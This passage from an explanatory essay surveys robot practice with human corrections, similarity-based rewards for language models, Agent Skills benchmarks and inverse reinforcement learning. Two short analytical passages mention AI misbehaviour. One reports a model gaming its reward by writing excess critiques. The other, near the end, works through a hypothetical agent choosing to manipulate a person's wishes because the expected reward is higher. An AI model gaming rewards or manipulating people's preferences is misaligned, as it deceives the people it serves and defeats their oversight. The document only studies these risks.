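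The person should make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore on its own. If the person keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, the program overestimates how promising the robot's situation was before the takeover, which can make training unstable. The person intervenes often at the start and less as the robot improves.

HG-DAgger uses the same kind of corrections but trains the robot to copy them. HIL-SERL treats a correction as evidence of what happens when the arm moves in a certain way, so the robot can drop the correction if something else works better.

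| Task | Hours of practice | Success from imitation | Success with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Plugging in a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
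| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average across all the tasks, including several that this table omits. For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, which had as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, making it a tougher comparison than cloning alone. For flipping and Jenga, correcting a fast movement halfway through is impractical, so the researchers used cloning instead, with 200 demonstrations for flipping and 50 for Jenga.

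They compared more methods on three of the tasks:

| Method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with no human examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| HG-DAgger | 29% | 41% | not tried |
| Practice with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cloning probably struggled with flipping because people are not very good at flipping things with a robot arm, and the policy that copied them was no better. Cloning 200 demonstrations worked no better than cloning 20 (46% against 47%). Compounding error probably wasn't the cause, since a flip takes less than four seconds and is largely a single motion. Practice solved the problem without any corrections. On the dashboard task, where two arms have to work together, the robot never succeeded without corrections.

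Luo and colleagues also mapped the robot arm's paths as it learned to plug in the memory card, to see how practice made it reliable. The paths gradually formed a funnel leading to the slot, and within the funnel the robot had learned which movements would bring it back on course. The paths under HG-DAgger were more spread out. This fits the account of compounding error, though the researchers analysed only one task this way.

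The robot also got faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for imitation. Discounting made the agent in the morning routine skip its shower, but it is useful here because it is fine for the robot to plug in a memory card faster than its teacher.

Some of the behaviour looks like what Ryle called training, as opposed to drill. When somebody forced the gripper open during a task, the robot picked the object up again and carried on. It also learned to let go of a badly held USB plug and take a better grip. The researchers attribute this to exploration during practice. Their evidence is videos rather than success rates, so we don't know how often these recoveries work.

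Most of the perfect scores come from 100 trials, and a robot that succeeds 100 times out of 100 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Each policy performs one task lasting a few seconds, and a person supervised its practice. To build the whole IKEA shelf, the researchers joined three policies together with scripted movements. HIL-SERL completed the shelf in 10 of 10 trials, and imitation in 1 of 10. The three imitation policies had succeeded 77%, 79% and 35% of the time separately, so errors build up from one stage to the next.

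### Making espresso from 5:30 in the morning

Physical Intelligence works with longer tasks and much larger models. Its *vision-language-action* models take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements for a robot's arms. They learn mainly by cloning tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) added practice to one of these models and tested it on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

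The method, called Recap, has to identify which actions in a long attempt were good. If a robot picks up the coffee-filled handle of an espresso machine at a bad angle, the mistake may only show much later, when the handle won't fit into the machine. Recap therefore uses a second model, the *value function*, trained to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete. A failed attempt counts as very far from complete.

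Suppose the value function predicts that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, which is 50 better than expected. This difference is the *advantage* of its actions. If the second prediction had been 580, the advantage would have been 20 − 50 = −30.

The program adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to each training example. During practice on a task, it generally sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's actions count as positive. The researchers then train the model to reproduce every action given its label, and they always supply the positive label when the robot is working. This is close to behaviour cloning, except that the robot also learns from its own attempts and uses the labels to tell good actions from bad ones.

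People correct the robot by taking over the controls, as in HG-DAgger, and the program always labels their actions as positive. Amin and colleagues write that taking over interrupts the robot and that even experts do it inconsistently. They also write that corrections are good for fixing big mistakes but not for making the robot faster or smoother. Once the robot folded T-shirts almost as fast as the person who had taught it, that person found it hard to correct at all.

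The amount of practice varied by task:

| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | None |
| Mixed laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Boxes | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |

The researchers count attempts rather than hours. An espresso attempt must finish within 200 seconds to succeed, so 843 attempts of that length would take about 47 hours.

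After practice, the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on everything but the mixed laundry. Compared with the same model trained further on demonstrations of each task, it failed about half as often on the mixed laundry and espresso, and completed more than twice as many per hour. The T-shirts are the best test of practice by itself, since nobody corrected the robot. Its success rate rose above 90% after one round, and it became 50% more productive over both rounds. On the boxes, it got slower after the first round, but the second round doubled its speed. It folded T-shirts less productively when the researchers trained it only on demonstrations and corrections, without its own attempts.

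Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, as it often did. After two rounds, it got the shirt right 97% of the time. They say that this can work without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

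The company's videos show the robot making coffee from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. and assembling 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These are impressive, but the company chose which demonstrations to publish. The robot still depended on people during training to judge whether it had succeeded, reset the task and correct it.

### Practice on the last millimetre

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a newer general model that it says is much better at handling things it hasn't trained on. The company had also published a quicker way to practise. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains only two small networks, because retraining billions of parameters on a few hours of experience would be slow and wasteful.

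The method first compresses the large model's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the *RL token*. This compression is trained so that another network can reconstruct the original representation from the token. An actor network then takes the token and the large model's proposed movement, and adjusts the movement. A critic network estimates how likely the adjusted movement is to succeed. The actor learns to choose movements that the critic rates highly, with a penalty for departing too far from the large model's proposal.

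OpenAI's *Minecraft* agent had a similar penalty, to protect skills that it would need later. The robot has only a few hours to improve, so its penalty keeps it from trying movements that are nothing like the ones it already knows. Its existing skills don't need protection, because the large model is frozen and training the small networks can't erase them.

The large model also plans 50 actions, or one second of movement, at once, and the small networks adjust shorter groups of them. Grouping actions leaves fewer decisions between an action and the reward at the end, so it is easier to work out which decisions led to success.

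Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving in screws, fastening zip ties, and plugging in a charger and a network cable. As with HIL-SERL, a person could take over during practice, and the reward depended only on whether that person judged the attempt a success. The robot became up to three times as fast at the hardest part of a task, and on some tasks it was faster than a person operating it by remote control. On the screws, where tiny errors matter, its success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

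## Step-by-step rewards from expert solutions for language models

Like the robots, a language model can copy an expert first and practise afterwards. It copies through *supervised fine-tuning*, a form of behaviour cloning in which the model reads a problem and part of an expert's solution and learns to write the expert's next token (a word or piece of a word). It then practises by attempting problems and earning a reward when the final answer is right. Both methods can fail when a small model works on problems much too hard for it.

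For such problems, *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) splits an expert's solution into steps, has the model write one step at a time, and rewards each step for how closely it resembles the expert's. Story Shaping also rewarded similarity to an example, but its agent had to make the same things true in its world, while this model has to write nearly the same text.

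### Eight wrong answers

The usual way to practise is to compare a model's attempts with one another. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times, eight in these experiments, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in eight is right and earns 1 point, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a right answer in a group of eight less than 1% of the time. Developers often drop such problems from training. This saves computing time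 but, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out, does not give the model a correct attempt to learn from.

Copying avoids this difficulty because the expert's solution is already correct. Deng and colleagues tried it with 1,000 hard questions, using DeepSeek R1, a much stronger language model, as the expert. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, had copied R1's full reasoning, its average score on maths tests fell from 24.6% to 16.6%. Copying only R1's shorter final solutions lowered it to 16.3%. A model of the same size trained by the creators of the question set scored even lower, at 11.7%. Deng and colleagues think that a small model with few examples fits the wording of long solutions and learns only shallow reasoning.

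### Four attempts at one equation

Suppose the problem is to solve 3x + 5 = 20, and the expert's solution has three steps:

1. Subtract 5 from both sides: 3x=15
2. Divide both sides by 3: x=5
3. Check the answer: 3×5+5=20

The program turns a solution of N steps into N − 1 exercises, so this one gives two. In one exercise the model sees only the problem and has to write step 1. In the other it sees the problem and the expert's step 1, and has to write step 2. Before each step the model writes down its thoughts, and its instructions tell it to be as casual and take as long as it likes. The program ignores these thoughts and compares only the step itself with the expert's:

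R = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the two steps, and M is the length of the parts that match. The program finds M by looking for the longest unbroken run that the two steps share, then looking for more matches to the left and right of it. A step that matches exactly scores 1, a step with nothing in common scores 0, and a reply that doesn't follow the required format scores −1.

Here are four attempts at step 1, compared character by character. To keep the sums short, they include only the equations.

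| Model's step | Correct? | M | T | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x=15 | Yes | 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 3x=25 | No | 4 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| x=5 | Yes, but skips a step | 3 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 15=3x | Yes | 2 | 10 | 0.40 | −1.56 |

The method is designed to give the model some feedback however badly it does. If all four attempts had been wrong, the one closest to the expert's step would still have earned the most. But the reward measures similarity to the expert's text, not whether the algebra is correct. In the second attempt the model added 5 instead of subtracting it, and training will make that mistake slightly more likely. Training will also discourage 15=3x, which is correct. The effect can be worse in a longer step, because one wrong digit among 100 characters lowers the reward by only 0.01. Training still moves the model in roughly the right direction, since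 nothing can score higher than the expert's own step.

Leaving the thoughts alone gives the model some freedom to work out how the expert decided what to do, which an expert's solution usually omits. Quixote's agent similarly filled in moves that the storytellers had skipped. Thoughts that tend to lead to the expert's step become more common, whatever their wording. However, Deng and colleagues found that the model did better still when they also gave it the title of the next step. In the example, that would mean telling it to subtract 5 from both sides and leaving it only the arithmetic. The title tells the model what to do next, and choosing that is much of an expert's skill.

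Every exercise also continues from the expert's own steps, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger was designed to address this problem in robots. Language models could learn to recover by practicing on whole problems, where they have to continue from whatever they have written.

### A gain of two or three points

Deng and colleagues tested the models on three American school maths competitions (AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 and 2025) and Minerva Math, a problem set they describe as more tractable than AIME. Their averages combine seven scores, one for Minerva Math and two for each competition. One competition score comes from a single attempt, in which the model always chose its most likely next token, and the other is the average of 32 attempts with some randomness.

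| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.6% |
| Copying full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Copying final solutions | 16.3% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 24.5% |
| Copying final solutions, then reward for the answer | 17.4% |
| R³ | 26.6% |
| Step-by-step likeness | 27.6% |
| Step-by-step likeness, then reward for the answer | 28.3% |

R³ is an earlier method that starts the model partway through a correct solution and rewards only the final answer. Practice repaired little of the damage from copying, but it helped slightly after the step-by-step rewards. With a three-billion-parameter model, step-by-step rewards followed by practice raised the average from 16.4% to 19.5%, compared with 17.7% for the final-answer reward alone.

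These gains are smaller than the paper's claim that small models learned "previously unlearnable" problems might suggest. The paper reports an average of 27.6% for step-by-step likeness, but the seven scores it prints average 26.9%, although the averages in the other rows are correct. One of the seven may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the lead over R³ is only 0.3 points. Single attempts are also noisy on 30-question tests such as AIME. The improvement from 13.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 is one more right answer. Over 32 attempts, the model improved from 10.5% to 13.2% on AIME 2024 but fell from 7.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2025.

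The method also depends on a filter that discards exercises on which all the attempts earn nearly the same reward. Without the filter, the trained model averaged 24.7%, about the same as the untrained model. Splitting the solution into steps also helped, since the model averaged 25.9% when it wrote the whole solution at once and earned a reward for how closely it matched the expert's.

The trained model wrote solutions of about the same length as before, so it wasn't gaining marks by writing more. It often stopped to think in the middle of a solution, unsurprisingly, since training had required some thought before every step. Asked for the smallest whole number for which 3x > 2x + 1, it worked out that x had to be greater than 1, then tried x = 2 and confirmed that 6 is greater than 5. Its checks varied in quality. After saying that Leo is not on the Milky Way, it "double-checked" by repeating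 what it remembered about each constellation.

### Fixing software one command at a time

For programming, the researchers took 5,000 recordings of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet making software repairs that other programs had confirmed worked. They divided the recordings into 134,000 exercises and rewarded Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for writing commands that resembled Claude's. They tested the Qwen model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

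| Model | Solved when given the right files | Solved when it had to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding model | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| SWE-Gym-7B, trained by copying | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| Step-by-step likeness | 14.8% | 8.6% |

Deng and colleagues call the comparison with SWE-Gym-7B direct and fair because both models started from the same base model. But SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it must have learned from different recordings, and some of the improvement may come from better examples. Deng and colleagues also did not test a model trained on the same problems with a reward for working repairs. They considered such training impractical because running the software is slow.

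Other developers have since made that kind of practice work. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model makes 64 attempts at each software problem, inspecting files, editing code and running tests, and earns a reward for passing the tests. This kind of reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from any other failure, as *SWE-RM* (2025) notes. *SWE-RM* therefore trains a separate model to judge attempts without running the code, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores individual steps against written criteria. These approaches give feedback along the way without requiring the model to do things as the expert did.

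### Rewarding the best wrong answer

Deng and colleagues presented their work at ICLR 2026. No other group appears to have published a replication, but several have criticised or modified this kind of reward.

*RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) trains models to use websites. Because a web address with the wrong date is nearly identical to the right one, it replaces text similarity with fixed grades. An action earns 1 if it is exactly right, 0.7 if the essential part is right, 0.3 if it is the right kind of action with the wrong details, and 0 otherwise. When every attempt is wrong, GRPO still rewards the least bad one, so *RMSWeb* uses GRPO only if at least one attempt is good enough. Otherwise it trains the model to copy the correct action. It therefore relies on copying for the hardest problems, where Deng and colleagues expected similarity rewards to help most.

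A model can also exploit the measure. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for covering the points that human critics had made, and the model learned to write too many critiques. The formula 2M / T is harder to exploit this way because extra text increases T. For example, adding five stray characters to "3x=15" lowers its reward from 1 to 0.67. Over a long task, an agent could still collect rewards by repeating a routine step that the expert also took. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) prevents this by rewarding a step only if it matches a later part of the example than any earlier step did. Quixote's tree uses nearly the same solution.

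Rewarding similarity to an expert also has advantages. In an example from *STAR* (2026), a model looks up information it already has. A reward that only checked whether the request was valid gave it full marks, but one that compared it with the best response gave it zero.

Copying the expert directly sometimes works better than these rewards. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) compared copying with a reward for matching the expert's choices on chemistry problems that required software tools. Copying had a higher success rate with all three models tested, by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Both methods used the same examples, but copying gives the model a correction at every token, while the reward gives it one number for a whole attempt. The reward also ignored the final written answer, which counted in the test. Copying may have suited this task better because sequences of tool calls are more regular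 than long mathematical arguments, though the experiment did not test this.

Another option is to use the expert's solution as a hint and reward the model only for the result, not for resembling the expert along the way. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts the model partway through a correct solution, as R³ does. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of the expert's actions to the problem only when every unaided attempt has failed, and searches for the shortest list that leads to a success. The model then learns from these successes to solve problems without the list. On GAIA, a test that requires searching the web, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.3% before training, 11.7% after practice without hints and 25.2% after practice with them.

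### Giving the model written instructions

All these methods change the model. Writing down how to do a task and letting the model read the instructions when it needs them takes far fewer resources. An *Agent Skill* is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples, that a language-model agent can open while it works. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and people soon shared about two million skills.

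To test whether Skills help, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SkillsBench*, a set of 87 tasks from areas such as science, finance and office work. Most would take a human specialist more than an hour. Contributors wrote the Skills from their own experience or took them from public collections, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Programs marked the results. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. In the first version, from February 2026, which had 86 tasks, Skills raised the average by a similar 16.2 points, but the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks have changed.

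With three of the combinations, the researchers also asked the agent to write its own Skills before starting the task.

| Model | No Skills | Skills by people | Skills by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

All three agents did worse with their own instructions than with none. Li and colleagues found that this happened because agents sometimes never opened the Skills they had written, used effort on writing Skills that they then lacked for the task, or followed confidently worded instructions that were wrong.

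The benefit of the human Skills is probably smaller in ordinary use. Li and colleagues dropped tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference, which tends to inflate the average. They also did not compare against agents that read an equal amount of irrelevant text. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that most studies give the agent a hand-picked Skill, whereas a working agent has to choose from the Skills that are installed. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, agents that searched for Skills and adapted them to the task gained less. On one test of computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 57.7% to 65.5%.

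### What the experts managed to write down

SkillsBench shows that people can write down much useful know-how. The most helpful Skills contained scripts with suitable settings already chosen, the best data sources and their peculiarities, and the exact file formats required. One set of instructions raised the success rate on its task from 1.9% to 94.4%. The laser builders' papers lacked such details, partly because the builders didn't know which ones mattered. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7, and software, at 11.6. Li and colleagues suggest that models had already learned much of what they needed for mathematics and software from their training text.

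Short and medium-length Skills raised success by about 20 points, but the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7 points. The models have read so much that a short note is often enough for them, just as the story about the furnace repairman was enough for the managers at Xerox.

Ryle's objection still applies to part of the result. Agents usually opened the right Skill, so many of their remaining failures came after they had read the advice, as with his chess player who could recite every maxim. On 13 of the 87 tasks, Skills lowered the success rate. Some prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better method that the agent would have chosen. Unlike the technicians' stories, these Skills described one correct procedure without showing when it applied. Li and colleagues propose that every Skill should state its limits and give a simpler alternative.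 That would help, but the agent would still have to judge whether its case fell within those limits.

The agents' poor instructions are weak evidence that the agents know more than they can tell (Polanyi's principle). They failed some tasks when following their own instructions that they could do without any, but unopened files and wasted effort explain some of those failures. The agents also had to write their instructions before attempting the task, while the human contributors were describing work they already knew how to do. A better test would be to ask agents to write instructions after succeeding at similar tasks, then give those instructions to a fresh agent.

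## Inverse reinforcement learning: what a person's choices reveal about their values

It can be easier to demonstrate a skill than to say how much each consideration should count. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. A driver trades off speed, a safe following distance and keeping to one lane, and a reward function would need a weight for each. They proposed demonstrating driving instead and having a computer infer the weights.

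*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. An agent that knew this reward could act sensibly in situations the demonstrations don't cover, which a policy trained to copy the person's actions often can't. Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists who defined the problem, has also proposed IRL as a way to teach machines human values.

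### Six steps round a flower bed

Suppose a person crossing a park comes to a flower bed. Going round it takes 6 steps and going straight across takes 4. Each step subtracts 1 point from the person's score, and trampling the flowers subtracts an unknown number of points, c. Going round is therefore worth −6 and going across is worth −4 − c. If the person goes round, and always picks the better option, c must be greater than 2.

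The walk reveals nothing more about c. Penalties of 2.1 and 2,000 explain it equally well, but at a larger bed where the short cut saves 10 steps, an agent that had inferred 2.1 would walk across and one that had inferred 2,000 would go round. The walk doesn't even show that steps have a negative reward. If every reward is zero, all routes are equally good, so a reward of zero fits any behaviour.

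Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy the best one, and found that this set is usually large. To choose among them, they suggested picking the reward that separates the observed behaviour most clearly from the alternatives. In the park, going round beats going across by c − 2 points, so this rule on its own would choose the largest penalty the designer allows. Its size would then depend on the designer's limit and add no evidence about the person.

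Observing the person's choices at more flower beds would add evidence. If the person goes round when the short cut saves 3 steps but walks across when it saves 6, the penalty lies between 3 and 6.

### Driving like the teacher

Abbeel and Ng found a way for an agent to do as well as its teacher without knowing the teacher's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which in the park would be the number of steps and the number of beds trampled. The person who goes round takes 6 steps and tramples no beds. Any policy with the same totals earns the same reward, whatever the weights are, so the agent only has to match them.

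Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its totals.
2. Find the weights that make the teacher better than every policy so far, by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise, train an agent with those weights as its reward, add its policy to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the park also has a 12-step route by the pond, and the first policy walks straight across. The teacher took 2 more steps than this policy and trampled one bed fewer, so the weights that put the teacher furthest ahead are 0.89 for a step and −0.45 for trampling. The squares of the weights may not add up to more than 1, and the example leaves out discounting. An agent trained on this reward goes by the pond, because every step adds reward. The weights must now put the teacher ahead of both policies, and the best ones are −0.12 for a step and −0.99 for trampling.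 The agent then goes round the bed in 6 steps, as the teacher did, and the algorithm stops.

The algorithm has settled on a penalty of 8 steps, one of many values above 2. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. Their guarantee covers only the setting where the teacher gave the demonstration. At the bed where the shortcut saves 10 steps, an agent with this reward would walk over the flowers, even if the teacher's own penalty was 2,000.

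Within its setting, the method needs few demonstrations because the number required depends on how many features there are, not on how many places the agent can be. On a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features, it came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions.

Abbeel and Ng also tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and it learned a policy from each. A person then chose the best policy for each style from 30 rounds of training.

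| Style | Teacher's share of time in collision | Agent's share | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars and prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Keep right, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

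The algorithm reproduced each style, including the dangerous ones, much as Quixote reproduced a bank robbery. The weights mostly make sense, but the algorithm inferred that the last teacher slightly liked collisions, when that teacher didn't care about them.

### When the person sometimes cuts across

People are rarely as consistent as these drivers. Suppose the person in the park goes round 90% of the time and cuts across the rest of the time. Someone who always chose the best route would do this only if the penalty were exactly 2, which would make the two routes equally good.

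Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for inconsistency by making better routes more likely without making them certain. They look for probabilities that match the person's average totals and otherwise favour no route over another. The answer is that the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. With a number b for how strongly the reward affects the choice, the two routes in the park get e^(−6b) and e^(−(4+c)b), so

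probability of going round = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(c − 2)))

If b is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either route, and if b is very large, they almost always pick the better one. If b is negative, they tend to pick the worse one. Ziebart and colleagues don't need b, because their weights can all grow or shrink together, but the park example needs it because the penalty for a step is fixed at 1.

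They applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose recorded driving covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The program learned how much weight the drivers gave to 22 features of a route, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and had it predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
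|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin (an earlier IRL method) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The drivers' choices therefore contained information that travel times did not, though the improvement is moderate. The results are weaker evidence of what the drivers valued, because a driver who avoids a road may dislike it or may wrongly believe it is slow, and the program will predict the same route either way.

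### Good choosers, bad choosers and mirror images

The taxi study assumes that drivers tend to choose what they prefer. How much of the answer comes from that assumption? In the park, going round 90% of the time requires b(c − 2) to be about 2.2, and many pairs of values fit:

| b | c | What sort of person this is | Chance of going round if the short cut saves 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | Dislikes trampling flowers and chooses fairly well | 14% |
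| 0.1 | 24 | Hates trampling flowers but chooses carelessly | 86% |
| −1 | −0.2 | Slightly enjoys trampling flowers and chooses badly | 99.8% |

The last column shows that we could tell these three people apart with a second flower bed. But this works only because the table assumes that everyone follows the same formula, with a value of b that doesn't change from bed to bed.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They show that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

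Watching the person in more places doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the reward is still open. Suppose somebody *gains* 1 point for every step and 4.2 points for trampling a flower bed, and has a b of −1. Going round is worth 6 points to them and going across is worth 8.2, but they tend to choose the worse option, so they go round 90% of the time. They will behave exactly like the first person in the table at every flower bed in the world, since the reversed reward and the reversed way of choosing always cancel out. (The third person in the table is different, because for them only the feeling about flowers is reversed, and steps still cost something.)

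An assistant that believed this account would try to help by taking the longest route it could find and trampling flowers along the way. One that thought the reward and its negative equally likely would have no reason to choose one action over another, because every action would be worth zero on average. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an agent does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes it lose at least half of the maximum possible loss.

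### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Most people would reject the mirror image as absurd, and one might hope that a preference for simple explanations would reject it too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They then give three explanations for any behaviour:

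- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The person gets a point for whatever they happen to do at each moment, and always takes the point.
- The person loses a point for whatever they happen to do, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these three empty explanations is a description of the behaviour plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour. The three are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

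A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to say which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for things, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their choices would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they label this a conjecture. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so the mirror image of the true explanation is about as simple as the explanation.

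Their result has a loophole, which they acknowledge. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The loophole isn't much use in practice, since a designer would have to know the true explanation to build a language that favoured it.

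People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call *normative assumptions*, which do not come from observation alone, and that a machine would need some too. They connect this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot alone establish what ought to be. But a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a designer who builds in normative assumptions also has to decide whose to use.

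### What an assumption costs

The obvious assumption is that b is positive, meaning that people on the whole choose what they prefer. This rules out the mirror image and the person who enjoys trampling, but the penalty could still be 4.2 or 24. Most methods therefore make further assumptions, which can be wrong.

Suppose the person's real b is 0.1 and a program assumes that it is 1. The real penalty is 24, but after watching 1,000 walks at the first bed, the program will estimate it at 4.2, give or take about 0.2. More walks will shrink that margin without correcting the estimate. At the bed where the short cut saves 10 steps, the program will cut across, while the person would go round 80% of the time.

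Treating mistakes as random also fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone may buy a cake every time they pass a bakery and regret it every time. A method that allows only for occasional mistakes will infer that this person wants the cake more than whatever they are giving up.

Smaller differences between models matter as well. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one in which drivers choose at each junction. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first stretch of road. In their model, drivers take each route a third of the time. In the other, they take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A program that assumed Ziebart's model but watched drivers who chose at each junction would infer that the separate route was worth 0.69 points more than the others, though the drivers had no preference.

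Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Another approach is to assume less. Armstrong and Mindermann point to one such method, which they call a promising first try. It starts with a planner close to the exponential formula and lets it adapt to a person's systematic mistakes.

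An assistant could also ask the person what they would do at the bed where the short cut saves 10 steps. One well-chosen question could reveal more than watching 1,000 walks past the smaller bed. But the answer is also behaviour, and the person's biases affect it too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a survey experiment in which changing the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. Questions also work best on knowledge that people can state, and Abbeel and Ng could not state the weights they used when driving.

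Inferring what people want from their choices becomes riskier when the agent can influence those choices. In a mild example from Armstrong and Mindermann, an advertising system manipulates people into buying a product and concludes that they like it. Suppose an agent can either serve a person honestly, for 10 points, or manipulate them into wanting something very easy to provide. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the new wish is what the person truly values, in which case manipulation earns 100 points. Otherwise it earns 5 points, measured by the person's real interests. The expected value of manipulation is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 points, so the agent would choose it even though it thinks the new wish is probably not genuine.

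### Looking inside the chooser

Evidence other than behaviour might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does have them. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both explain the call.

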